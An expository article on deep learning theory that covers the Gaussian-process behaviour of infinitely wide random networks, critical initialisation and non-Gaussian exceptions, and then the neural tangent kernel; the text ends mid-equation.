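# The infinite-width limit of deep neural networks and its finite-width corrections

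## Neural networks, width and random starting weights

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, built from simple units called neurons that are arranged in successive layers. The number of neurons in a layer is its width. A network's behaviour is hard to calculate from first principles at any realistic width, but much of it becomes easy to calculate in the infinite-width limit, where the width goes to infinity. To describe networks of large but finite width, theorists add terms called finite-width corrections to the infinite-width result. These corrections shrink as the width *n* grows, and the series that collects them in powers of 1/*n* is called the 1/*n* expansion.

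The longest treatment is Roberts and Yaida's book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), which draws on joint research with Boris Hanin and works out the first finite-width correction in detail for one family of networks. Its definitions are a convenient place to start.

### The layer equation

That family is the fully connected network, also called the multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron of the layer before. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, its bias. The total is the neuron's preactivation, *z*. For neuron *i* of the first layer, and an input *x* made of $n_0$ numbers,

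$$z_i^{(1)} = b_i^{(1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n_0} W_{ij}^{(1)} x_j .$$

Every later layer does the same to the signals from the layer before it, after passing each one through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\, \sigma\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The superscript gives the layer. The preactivations of the last layer, layer *L*, are the network's output $f(x;\theta)$, where θ stands for all the weights and biases. The depth *L* counts the output layer, so the network has *L* − 1 hidden layers, the ones between input and output. Some papers count only the hidden layers, and *H* then denotes their number.

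For example, a network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and a single output has depth 4 and 91 parameters. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the depth but with the square of the width.

A network of depth 1 uses only the first equation. It has no hidden layers or activation function, and its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the same model as in ordinary linear regression.

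Two common activation functions are the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is close to *z* for small *z* and flattens out at +1 and −1. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so it acts the same way on signals of any size, whereas tanh acts quite differently on signals much smaller than 1 and much larger than 1. This difference matters in deep networks. If σ were linear, stacking layers would add little to the range of functions a network can express, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum.

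### Random weights, then training

Before training, practitioners draw the parameters' starting values at random. If all the parameters started at zero, every neuron in a hidden layer would perform the same computation, and the layer would behave as if it had one neuron. In the convention of Roberts and Yaida, each bias and weight comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The variance is $C_b$ for a bias and $C_W/n$ for a weight, where *n* is the width of the layer that feeds the weight.

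The division by *n* keeps the sums under control. Suppose 10,000 incoming signals each have size 1. With weights of variance 1, the weighted sum has a typical size of 100, and it would keep growing with the width. With weights of variance 1/n, its typical size is 1 at any width. In general the variance of a preactivation is

$$C_b + C_W \times (\text{average squared incoming signal}),$$

which does not grow just because there are more neurons. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, identify this with a rule that engineers have had since the 1990s, LeCun initialisation, under which the typical weight shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Other scalings are possible and lead to other infinite-width limits. A rule that fixes how initial weights and learning rates scale with width is a parametrisation.

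The weights are random, so the function that the untrained network computes is random too. The ensemble is the set of all networks that can be produced by drawing weights from the same distribution. Most of the theory concerns the ensemble's average and how far a single network tends to stray from it. If the spread is small, results about the average are also approximately true of the one network that someone trains.

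Training then adjusts the parameters to fit examples. Given inputs $x_\alpha$ with known correct outputs $y_\alpha$, a common measure of the misfit, or loss, is the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_\alpha \big(f(x_\alpha;\theta) - y_\alpha\big)^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps. Each step computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameter the other way:

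$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \eta\, \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta}.$$

The positive number η is the learning rate. To first order in η, one step changes the loss by −η times the sum of the squared slopes. This change cannot be positive, so a small enough step never worsens the fit to the training examples. The guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the training set, where users care about the network's performance. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a different small batch of examples at each step.

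### Kernels, Gaussian processes, cumulants and Bayesian learning

We can explain most of the remaining terms with a toy network that has one input number and no hidden layers, $f(x) = ax + b$. If we draw *a* and *b* independently from Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, each draw gives a random straight line.

A **kernel** is a function of two inputs that measures how similarly a model treats them. For the random line, the natural kernel is the covariance of its heights at two points, $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. The heights at *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 have covariance 7 and mostly rise and fall together, while those at 1 and −1 have covariance 0, so knowing one height doesn't help predict the other.

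A **Gaussian process** is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The random line is an example. When the mean is zero, the kernel determines the distribution, which is why much of the infinite-width theory consists of calculating kernels.

**Bayesian learning** starts with a distribution over functions, the prior, and conditions it on data to get a new distribution, the posterior. Suppose we learn that the random line passes through height 2 at *x* = 1. The expected height at *x* = 3 then moves from 0 to 4, and the variance there drops from 10 to 2. Both numbers follow from the kernel by simple algebra, as they would for any Gaussian process. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists exact Bayesian inference in closed form among the benefits of the infinite-width limit.

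For neural networks, the prior is usually the ensemble of random starting networks. The Bayesian setting does not require gradient descent, and Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, chose it because it does not depend on a particular learning rule. However, the posterior also describes networks after Langevin training, a noisy version of gradient descent, has run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The Bayesian setting leaves out anything that depends on the path of training, such as the effect of the order in which examples arrive.

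The last term, **cumulant**, measures departures from the Gaussian. A moment is an average of a product of random quantities, such as the average of $z^4$. A cumulant is a moment with the parts explained by lower moments removed. For a variable symmetric about zero, the fourth cumulant is

$$\mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z^2]\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. A Gaussian of variance 1 has $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 3$, so its fourth cumulant is 0. A coin toss scored as +1 or −1 gives 1 − 3 = −2. All cumulants above the second vanish for a Gaussian, and Roberts and Yaida call a distribution nearly Gaussian when those cumulants are small without being zero.

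### Why large systems simplify, and how to correct for their being finite

Physicists routinely make a complicated system easier to understand by assuming it has infinitely many parts. Simon and colleagues give the ideal gas law as the model case. Its derivation assumes infinitely many particles, yet the law accurately describes real parcels of gas.

The mechanism shows up already in coin tosses. Toss *n* fair coins, score each one +1 or −1, add the scores and divide by $\sqrt{n}$. The variance of the result is 1 whatever *n* is. The fourth cumulant is −2/n, which is −2 for a single coin and −0.02 for a hundred. Nearly everything particular to coins has washed out, and what remains is close to a Gaussian that the variance alone describes. What is left over has size 1/n. A preactivation in a wide network is also a sum of many random contributions, scaled in the same way, and this is the root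 of the claim that a very wide random network is a Gaussian process. (The coins are independent, though, and the neurons of a deep layer all draw on the same earlier neurons, so the claim needs more argument than the coins do.)

Roberts and Yaida take the width to infinity while keeping the depth fixed. They judge that taking the depth to infinity at fixed width produces something hopelessly complicated and of no practical use.

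Perturbation theory is the standard way back from the idealised system to the real one. It begins with a case that has an exact solution, then treats the difference between that case and the real one as a small extra term and calculates its effects order by order. Roberts and Yaida introduce it by deforming a Gaussian. With a single variable of variance 1, the deformed distribution is

$$p(z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{\epsilon z^4}{24}\right),$$

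where ε is small and positive. At ε = 0 this is the bell curve. Expanding in ε turns every average into a sum of Gaussian averages, all of them known, and to first order the variance becomes 1 − ε/2 and the fourth cumulant −ε. One small number controls both how much the spread changes and how far the shape departs from the Gaussian. In a wide network, 1/n takes the place of ε.

The same example shows how the method can fail. The next term in the variance is +2ε²/3. At ε = 0.1 it adds less than 0.007 to a first-order answer of 0.95. At ε = 1 it is larger than the first-order term, so cutting the series short makes no sense. Whether 1/n is small enough for a given network depends on the network's depth as well as its width.

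Physicists call the Gaussian case free and the extra terms interactions. Roberts and Yaida say that variables interact when no change of coordinates makes them statistically independent. A rotation can always make correlated Gaussian variables independent, but not variables with a general fourth-order term. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) argues that a finite network is better thought of as an interacting theory in its own right than as a flawed copy of the infinite one, which would make the corrections more than technical error.

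### Three obstacles to a theory of trained networks

Roberts and Yaida want the distribution of the function that a network computes after training. To see why this is hard, write θ for the starting parameters and θ* for the trained ones, and expand the trained function around the start. Treating θ as if it were a single number,

$$f(x;\theta^\star) = f(x;\theta) + (\theta^\star - \theta)\frac{df}{d\theta} + \frac12(\theta^\star-\theta)^2\frac{d^2 f}{d\theta^2} + \dots$$

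This is a Taylor series, with every derivative taken at the starting parameters.

One obstacle is that the series has infinitely many terms, and a decent approximation needs more terms the further training moves the parameters. According to Roberts and Yaida, infinite width removes this problem almost entirely, because the terms with second and higher derivatives effectively vanish, leaving only *f* and its first derivative. At first order in 1/n, the second and third derivatives also contribute, while higher derivatives remain negligible.

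The random starting weights also make a network hard to analyze. Each draw of the weights gives a different *f*, a different first derivative and different higher derivatives. A theory needs the joint distribution of all these random functions, which in general depend on one another in complicated ways. In the infinite-width limit, *f* and its first derivative become statistically independent, and each has a simple distribution. At order 1/n the joint distribution is only nearly simple, but it can still be worked out with perturbation theory.

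Training reaches θ* through many nonlinear steps, and the result can depend on the starting weights, every derivative in the series, the training examples and the training algorithm. At infinite width the training dynamics are linear, so θ* has an explicit formula that does not depend on the details of the algorithm.

Experiments contradict that last simplification, since the functions real networks learn do depend on the training algorithm. Roberts and Yaida also find that, in the limit, training does not change how the hidden layers respond to an input. The network therefore learns no representation of its data, although learned representations are widely thought to be central to why deep networks work. They use the 1/n expansion to recover both representation learning and the dependence on the algorithm while keeping the calculation manageable.

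Roberts and Yaida write in their preface that the infinite-width limit "corresponds to a zero-hidden-layer network", and they use it "only as a starting point". They mean that the trained infinite network is linear in its parameters and behaves like a linear regression on fixed, random functions of the input. Taken literally, the statement looks wrong, because a zero-hidden-layer network has no neurons between input and output, while the limit has infinitely many. With one input number, a zero-hidden-layer network can also represent only straight lines, while a very wide tanh network can represent curves.

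Justifying that claim requires explaining what a very wide network computes before training and how gradient descent then changes it. Experiments are needed to show how well the result matches networks of ordinary size. The book is little help here, because Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas numerically but chose not to print the plots.

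## Why a very wide random network is a Gaussian process

If we feed one fixed input to many networks from the same ensemble, the outputs are distributed around zero. In narrow networks, the shape of this distribution depends on the activation function and the width. As the hidden layers widen, the distribution approaches a Gaussian, and the random function approaches a Gaussian process. We can compute the kernel of this process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel *K*, by applying a short formula once per layer.

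All the randomness here comes from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that work on wide random networks almost exclusively studies this case, and contrasts it with how one particular network behaves over random inputs. So a Gaussian limit over random weights does not imply that a single network's outputs over a data set are Gaussian.

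### One hidden layer

Radford Neal obtained the first result of this kind in the 1990s, for networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, the value of output neuron *i* is its bias plus a sum of *n* terms $W_{ij}^{(2)}\,\sigma\big(z_j^{(1)}(x)\big)$, one for each hidden neuron *j*.

Each hidden neuron has its own independent weights and bias, so the *n* terms of the sum are independent draws from one distribution, with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/*n*. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a Gaussian as *n* grows. For any finite set of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the outputs form a vector that is a sum of *n* independent random vectors, so by the multidimensional version of the theorem they become jointly Gaussian in the same limit. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) notes that this is the definition of a Gaussian process.

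The kernel comes from multiplying the outputs at two inputs and averaging. Weights from different hidden neurons are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish, and the *n* remaining terms contribute $C_W/n$ times the same average:

$$K^{(2)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z^{(1)}(x))\,\sigma(z^{(1)}(x'))\big].$$

If the weights are Gaussian, the first layer's preactivations are Gaussian at any width, with kernel $K^{(1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\, x\cdot x'/n_0$.

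The weights don't have to be Gaussian. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, requires only that they have mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments, so they could be set by coin tosses. The original distributions can still affect the limit in two ways. Each neuron has only one bias, so there is no averaging over biases, and a fixed non-Gaussian bias distribution leaves the output non-Gaussian at every width. Hanin therefore assumes Gaussian biases. The first layer sums over the $n_0$ inputs, and $n_0$ stays finite, so its preactivations needn't be Gaussian and the average in $K^{(2)}$ can depend on the details of the weight distribution.

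### How neurons that share inputs become independent

The argument gets harder with a second hidden layer. The neurons in that layer all receive signals from the same *n* neurons, so it is not obvious that we can treat them as independent in the next layer. Hanin notes that Neal's thesis wrongly states that the neurons are independent because the weights going into them are. Independent weights guarantee only that the neurons are uncorrelated, which is weaker. If the first layer's signals happen to be unusually large in one draw of the network, every neuron in the second layer is likely to have a value far from zero, some positive and some negative. The size of one neuron's value therefore gives information about the size of another's, even though its sign gives none about the other's sign.

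To see what the neurons share, hold the first layer fixed and redraw only the second layer's weights. With Gaussian weights, the second-layer preactivations at an input *x* are now independent Gaussians, all with the same variance

$$\widehat K = C_b + \frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z_j^{(1)}(x)\big)^2 .$$

This number is the only random quantity the neurons share. It is an average over *n* neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value as the width grows. Once it is constant, the neurons are independent.

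For example, for ReLU neurons with $C_W = 2$, $C_b = 0$ and first-layer preactivations of variance 1, $\widehat K$ has mean 1 and variance 5/*n*. The covariance between the squares of two second-layer neurons equals that variance, so it falls from 0.5 at width 10 to 0.005 at width 1,000.

Lee and colleagues note in an appendix that, with Gaussian weights, each layer is exactly a Gaussian process at any width, given the kernel measured on the previous layer's neurons. A finite network is therefore a chain of random kernels, each depending only on the one before it and fluctuating around its expected value with a variance of order 1/*n*. These fluctuations are the starting point for the finite-width corrections, and they vanish at infinite width, where every kernel becomes deterministic.

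### From two layers to many

Lee and colleagues extend the result to any depth by taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. When they widen a given layer, the layer before it already consists of infinitely many independent Gaussian neurons, so the one-layer argument applies again.

No layer of a real network is infinitely wide, so a proof that takes the layers to infinite width one at a time leaves a gap. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) explain in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that at finite width the signals entering a deep layer are only approximately Gaussian, and the rate at which they approach the limit could in principle affect the layers above. Their theorem covers hidden layers that all grow together, possibly at very different rates.

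The proof replaces independence with exchangeability, which means that shuffling the neurons of a layer leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A central limit theorem from 1958 covers exchangeable terms under three conditions: the terms are uncorrelated, their squares become uncorrelated in the limit, and their third moments do not grow too fast. Most of the proof by Matthews and colleagues establishes the condition on the squares, layer by layer. This condition expresses the same fact as the shrinking variance of $\widehat K$ above. The proof also requires the activation function to stay within a linear envelope, $|\sigma(z)| \le c + m|z|$ for some constants *c* and *m*, as ReLU and tanh do. This bound prevents the activation function from turning a Gaussian signal into a heavy-tailed one.

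Hanin's proof is closer to the intuition. Given the previous layer, each neuron is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, with a random covariance that is an average over the previous layer's neurons. In a deep network these neurons are dependent, but weakly enough for the law of large numbers to hold, so the average converges to its expected value. Hanin finds it "somewhat unnatural" to take the layer widths to infinity one at a time, and no help in studying finite-width corrections. That limit removes each layer's fluctuations before they can affect the next layer.

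*Beyond IID weights* (2023) proves that the Gaussian limit holds even when the weights are not independent, as long as they are uncorrelated and exchangeable. Some sparse and low-rank weight matrices meet these conditions.

Matthews and colleagues also checked the limit numerically by comparing the outputs of 2,000 random ReLU networks at ten inputs with 2,000 draws from the predicted Gaussian process. At each depth, the two distributions moved closer as the width grew, though more slowly in deeper networks.

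### The kernel recursion

The formula for the second layer holds for every later one:

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big],\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\end{pmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K^{(\ell)}(x,x)&K^{(\ell)}(x,x')\\ K^{(\ell)}(x,x')&K^{(\ell)}(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Here *u* and *v* are one neuron's preactivations at the two inputs. For each pair of inputs, only the two variances and the covariance pass from layer to layer. The width and the individual neurons no longer appear.

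Depth and activation function affect the limit only through the formula for *K*. Once *K* is calculated, the limit is a Gaussian process like any other. Matthews and colleagues call this an "equivalent flat representation", and it bears on the claim that the limit corresponds to a network with no hidden layers. In Bayesian learning with fixed variances $C_b$ and $C_W$, data change the distribution over functions through linear algebra on *K*, but *K* itself does not change. Matthews and colleagues see this as a possible drawback, since a fixed kernel cannot learn a hierarchy of features from the data.

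For most activation functions the average over *u* and *v* is a two-dimensional integral that has to be done numerically. Lee and colleagues cut the cost by rescaling all inputs to the same length and computing one lookup table, which then serves every pair of inputs at every layer. For the ReLU there is a closed formula, which Cho and Saul found in 2009 while designing kernels to imitate multilayer networks. With θ the angle whose cosine is the correlation of *u* and *v*,

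$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = C_b + \frac{C_W}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^{(\ell)}(x,x)\,K^{(\ell)}(x',x')}\;\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Take $C_W = 2$ and $C_b = 0$. Setting the two inputs equal makes θ zero, and the formula returns $K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x) = K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$, so the variance is the same in every layer. The correlation ρ = cos θ between two different inputs changes according to

$$\rho' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

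Two orthogonal inputs (θ = π/2) have correlation 0. The first hidden layer raises the correlation to 1/π, or 0.318, the second to 0.494 and the third to 0.605. The corresponding angle falls from 90° to about 71°, then 60°, then 53°.

The correlation rises because a ReLU never returns a negative number. Even if two preactivations are independent at first, their ReLU outputs both have a positive mean, which makes the next layer's preactivations positively correlated. The correlation keeps rising with each layer. Expanding the formula for small angles shows that after many layers it falls short of 1 by about $9\pi^2/(2\ell^2)$. This gap shrinks as a power of the depth, which is slower than exponential, but a very deep ReLU network at initialisation still maps all inputs of equal length to nearly the same output.

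### Critical initialisation

For general variances, the ReLU formula with equal inputs becomes

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x) = C_b + \frac{C_W}{2}\,K^{(\ell)}(x,x).$$

The factor of one half arises because the ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric signal to zero. With no biases, each layer multiplies the variance by $C_W/2$. Over 50 layers, $C_W = 1$ shrinks the variance by a factor of about $10^{15}$, while $C_W = 3$ enlarges it by a factor of more than 600 million. Only $C_W = 2$ keeps it constant, so this is the critical initialisation for ReLU networks. If $C_b$ is positive at $C_W = 2$, each layer adds the same amount to the variance, which then grows linearly with depth.

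For other activation functions we also need to ask what happens to the difference between two nearby inputs. A small difference in the preactivations passes through the slope of σ and then through the next layer's random weights. Its average square is therefore multiplied at each layer by

$$\chi = C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u)^2\big].$$

When χ < 1, nearby inputs merge as they pass through the network, and when χ > 1 they separate, so the critical case is χ = 1. A ReLU has slope 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so $\chi = C_W/2$ and the critical value is again $C_W = 2$.

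With tanh and no biases, the critical value is $C_W = 1$. Tanh passes small signals almost unchanged, so the weights don't have to compensate for zeroed negative inputs, as they do with ReLU. The variance still falls with depth at this value, roughly as 1/(2ℓ), because tanh slightly shrinks its inputs. With biases, the critical values form a curve in the plane of $C_W$ and $C_b$.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied the phases on either side of that curve in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. In the ordered phase, where χ < 1, the shared biases dominate and any two inputs end up perfectly correlated. In the chaotic phase, where χ > 1, the random weights pull inputs apart until their correlation settles below 1. To test the recursion, they simulated individual tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and the variances and correlations agreed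 well with the predictions. The variance typically came close to its final value within 4 layers, while the correlation took about 20. They also passed a circle of inputs through random networks. As the theory predicts, the circle contracted around a point in the ordered phase and became increasingly tangled in the chaotic phase.

These comparisons used single networks, while the theory describes an average over an ensemble of networks. They work because the kernel is an average over a layer's neurons, and in a single sufficiently wide network that average is close to its expected value.

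Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, asked whether the phases matter for training. Away from criticality, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value as $e^{-\ell/\xi}$, where ξ is a depth scale measured in layers. In the ordered phase, $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$, which is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, about 99.5 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1.

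Gradients follow a similar rule backward through the network. Their average square is multiplied by χ for each layer between a weight and the output, so at χ = 0.9 it falls by a factor of about $10^{11}$ over 240 layers. The derivation assumes that the weights used to compute gradients are independent of those that produced the output, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks of depth 240 and width 300 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The gradients vanished exponentially in the ordered phase and exploded exponentially in the chaotic phase, at close to the predicted rates. They attributed deviations near the critical point mainly to the networks' finite size.

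Then they trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, while varying the weight variance. Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ. This rule held for both data sets, two optimisers and different training times, though they could not explain the number six. By that depth the difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. They also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. In theory any amount of dropout keeps ξ finite, and in the experiments switching off 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

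Dropout also helps separate two possible causes of failure, lost information about the inputs and vanishing gradients. Near the critical point, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable, but the correlation between two inputs still settles within a finite depth. Schoenholz and colleagues found that ξ, the depth scale of that correlation, predicted which networks would train. An experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that lost information matters, since it involved no gradients. They made predictions with the infinite-width Gaussian process for a grid of weight and bias variances. Accuracy was high near the critical curve and poor far from it, and it dropped off faster for deeper kernels. Far from criticality, they argue, a deep kernel has nearly the same value for all pairs of different inputs, and eventually the differences become too small for the computer's numerical precision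 to resolve.

The ordered and chaotic phases do not carry over directly to ReLU networks. Schoenholz and colleagues exclude activation functions without an upper bound, because the variance may never converge. Lee and colleagues instead divide ReLU networks into a phase where the variance stays finite and nonzero and one where it grows without limit or vanishes. In both phases, inputs become fully correlated with depth. Without biases, $C_W$ cancels out of the correlation, so the correlation sequence 0, 0.318, 0.494, 0.605 is the same at every weight variance. Critical initialisation in such a network controls the size of signals and gradients but cannot stop the inputs from becoming more correlated.

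### When the limit is not Gaussian

Matthews and colleagues observe that the central limit theorem needs many terms, bounded variance and independence, and that anyone who wants to avoid a Gaussian process should strongly violate one of these conditions.

Heavy-tailed weights violate the condition on the variance. If the probability that a weight exceeds *t* in size falls off as $t^{-\alpha}$ with α below 2, the variance is infinite, and a few very large weights dominate the sum however many neurons contribute. The sum must then be divided by roughly $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt n$. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) replaces the central limit theorem with the result that suitably scaled sums of this kind converge to α-stable distributions, which are bell-shaped with heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution is the case α = 1, and the average of any number of independent Cauchy variables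 has the same distribution as one of them.

Neal had already considered heavy-tailed weights in networks with one hidden layer. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti treated deep networks with α-stable weights in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020). Jung, Lee and colleagues extended this to other heavy-tailed weights and let α differ from layer to layer in *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021). Neurons in the same layer still become independent in their limit, so the averaging argument still applies, although the limit is no longer Gaussian. In *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024), the limit is Gaussian conditional on a set of random scale factors, and each layer contributes one source of these factors.

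Jung and colleagues concede that heavy-tailed starting weights are uncommon in practice. A better reason to study heavy tails is that the weights of some trained networks look heavy-tailed, and *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* mentions the conjecture that heavy-tailed processes describe high-performing finite networks more closely. But this concerns weights after training, so it does not count against the Gaussian limit at initialization.

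A narrow layer violates the condition on the number of terms. If one hidden layer keeps a fixed width *k* while the others grow, the variance $\widehat K$ that it passes on is an average over only *k* neurons, so it stays random. In the ReLU example above, the variance of $\widehat K$ stays at 5/*k*. If the layer is a single ReLU neuron and the network has no biases, then for any given input the neuron outputs 0 in half of the ensemble, and those networks also return exactly 0. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) proves that the limit in such cases is a composition of Gaussian processes, where the random output of one becomes the input of the next.

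Attention layers are the most important exception in practice, because they are central to transformers, the architecture of most large language models. An attention layer processes a sequence of vectors, such as one per word. For each position it computes a weighted average over all positions, and the weights depend on scores. To get the score of position *j* for position *i*, the layer multiplies the vector at *i* by one random matrix to give a query *q*, multiplies the vector at *j* by another to give a key *k*, and takes

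$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} q_a k_a .$$

The softmax function turns the scores for position *i* into positive weights that add up to 1. One such set of matrices is called a head, and a layer usually has several.

The earlier argument fails because of how the score is scaled. The products $q_a k_a$ have mean zero, so their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt n$, and the score remains random at infinite width. All *n* components of the output at a position use the same scores, so they share randomness that averaging does not remove. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) proved in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* that, in the limit, the scores are jointly Gaussian and the output is Gaussian given the scores. This makes the output as a whole non-Gaussian, with heavier tails. For example, if four positions have uncorrelated vectors with variance 1, the output of a head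 has variance 1/4 when it spreads its attention evenly and variance 1 when it attends to only one position. The limit is a mixture of Gaussians with all the variances in between.

Their proof used Tensor Programs, Greg Yang's framework for computing infinite-width limits of many architectures. In simulations with four positions and two heads, at widths from 16 to 1,024, the measured output distribution moved steadily towards the predicted one as the width grew.

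There are two ways to restore the Gaussian limit. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) lets the number of heads go to infinity, which averages out the randomness of the scores. Yang instead divides the scores by *n* rather than $\sqrt n$, but then every score tends to zero and the layer attends equally to all positions. Sakai and colleagues object that neither resembles real transformers, which use the $\sqrt n$ scaling and typically have between 1 and 128 heads. Their theorem covers a single attention layer before training, and they describe the extension to several layers as a remaining challenge.

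## Why training an infinitely wide network amounts to fitting a linear model

The Gaussian process of the last section describes untrained networks. Training also stays simple in the infinite-width limit, even though gradient descent changes every weight in every layer and the output depends on those weights nonlinearly. So many weights contribute to the change in output that each one barely has to move.

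### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the steps of gradient descent are so small that we can treat training as continuous in time. With the squared error, the parameters then move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_\alpha \big(f(x_\alpha;\theta)-y_\alpha\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_\alpha;\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta f$ is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to all the parameters. By the chain rule, the output at any input *x*, whether or not it is in the training set, moves according to

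$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_\alpha \Theta(x,x_\alpha)\,\big(f(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much a small gradient step on one input changes the output at another. If $\Theta(x,x_\alpha)$ is large and positive, a step that raises the output at $x_\alpha$ also raises it at *x*.

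For the random line $f(x) = ax + b$, the derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are *x* and 1, so $\Theta(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. This kernel does not depend on *a* or *b*, so it is the same for every random line and never changes during training. In a network with hidden layers, the derivatives depend on the current weights, so Θ varies from one random network to the next and keeps changing during training. The equation for $df/dt$ is exact at any width, but we can solve it only if we know Θ throughout training.

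### How far the weights move

A network with one hidden layer shows what width does to this problem. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\sigma\big(h_j(x)\big),\qquad h_j(x) = w_j\cdot x,$$

where the input has length 1, and draw each $a_j$ and each component of $w_j$ from a Gaussian with variance 1. Before training, this is the same random function as one with output weights of variance 1/*n*. The difference is that the factor $1/\sqrt n$ now also appears in the derivatives. This convention is called the NTK parametrisation. With weights of variance 1/*n*, dividing their learning rate by the width has the same effect.

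The derivative of *f* with respect to any one parameter is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so gradient descent with a learning rate that does not depend on the width moves each parameter by about $1/\sqrt n$. At a width of 10,000, a weight of typical size 1 moves by about 0.01. This changes the output by the derivative times the movement, or about 0.0001. But gradient descent moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, so the contributions have the same sign, and 10,000 of them add up to a change of order 1, which is enough to fit the data.

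Training hardly changes the hidden neurons. Each preactivation $h_j(x)$ shifts by about 0.01, and the shift goes to zero as the width grows. These small shifts can still change the output because the shift of neuron *j* is proportional to its output weight $a_j$, so the shifts all move the output in the same direction. Random shifts of the same size would change the output by only about 0.01.

In the next term of the Taylor series, the second derivatives of *f* are again of size $1/\sqrt n$, but they multiply the square of a movement, which is $1/n$. Summing over *n* neurons gives at most $1/\sqrt n$, so this term vanishes in the limit and only the linear term is left.

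The same counting argument works in deeper networks, except that a weight between two hidden layers moves by only about 1/*n*, because the change is spread over $n^2$ such weights (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*). The preactivations still move by about $1/\sqrt n$. These results depend on the factor in front of the sum. Dividing the output by *n* instead, with a suitably larger learning rate, gives a different limit in which the hidden neurons do move.

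### The kernel freezes

For the one-hidden-layer network, the NTK is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big[\sigma\big(h_j(x)\big)\sigma\big(h_j(x')\big) + a_j^2\,\sigma'\big(h_j(x)\big)\sigma'\big(h_j(x')\big)\,x\cdot x'\Big].$$

This is an average over $n$ independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the same value for every draw of the weights. Because each $a_j$ and $h_j$ moves by a vanishing amount during training, the average also stays constant.

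Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for fully connected networks of any depth. At initialisation the NTK converges to a deterministic kernel, and it then stays constant over any fixed stretch of training. In the NTK parametrisation, with the variances $C_W$ and $C_b$ of the last section, the limiting kernel obeys

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)\big]\,\Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x'),\qquad \Theta^{(1)} = K^{(1)},$$

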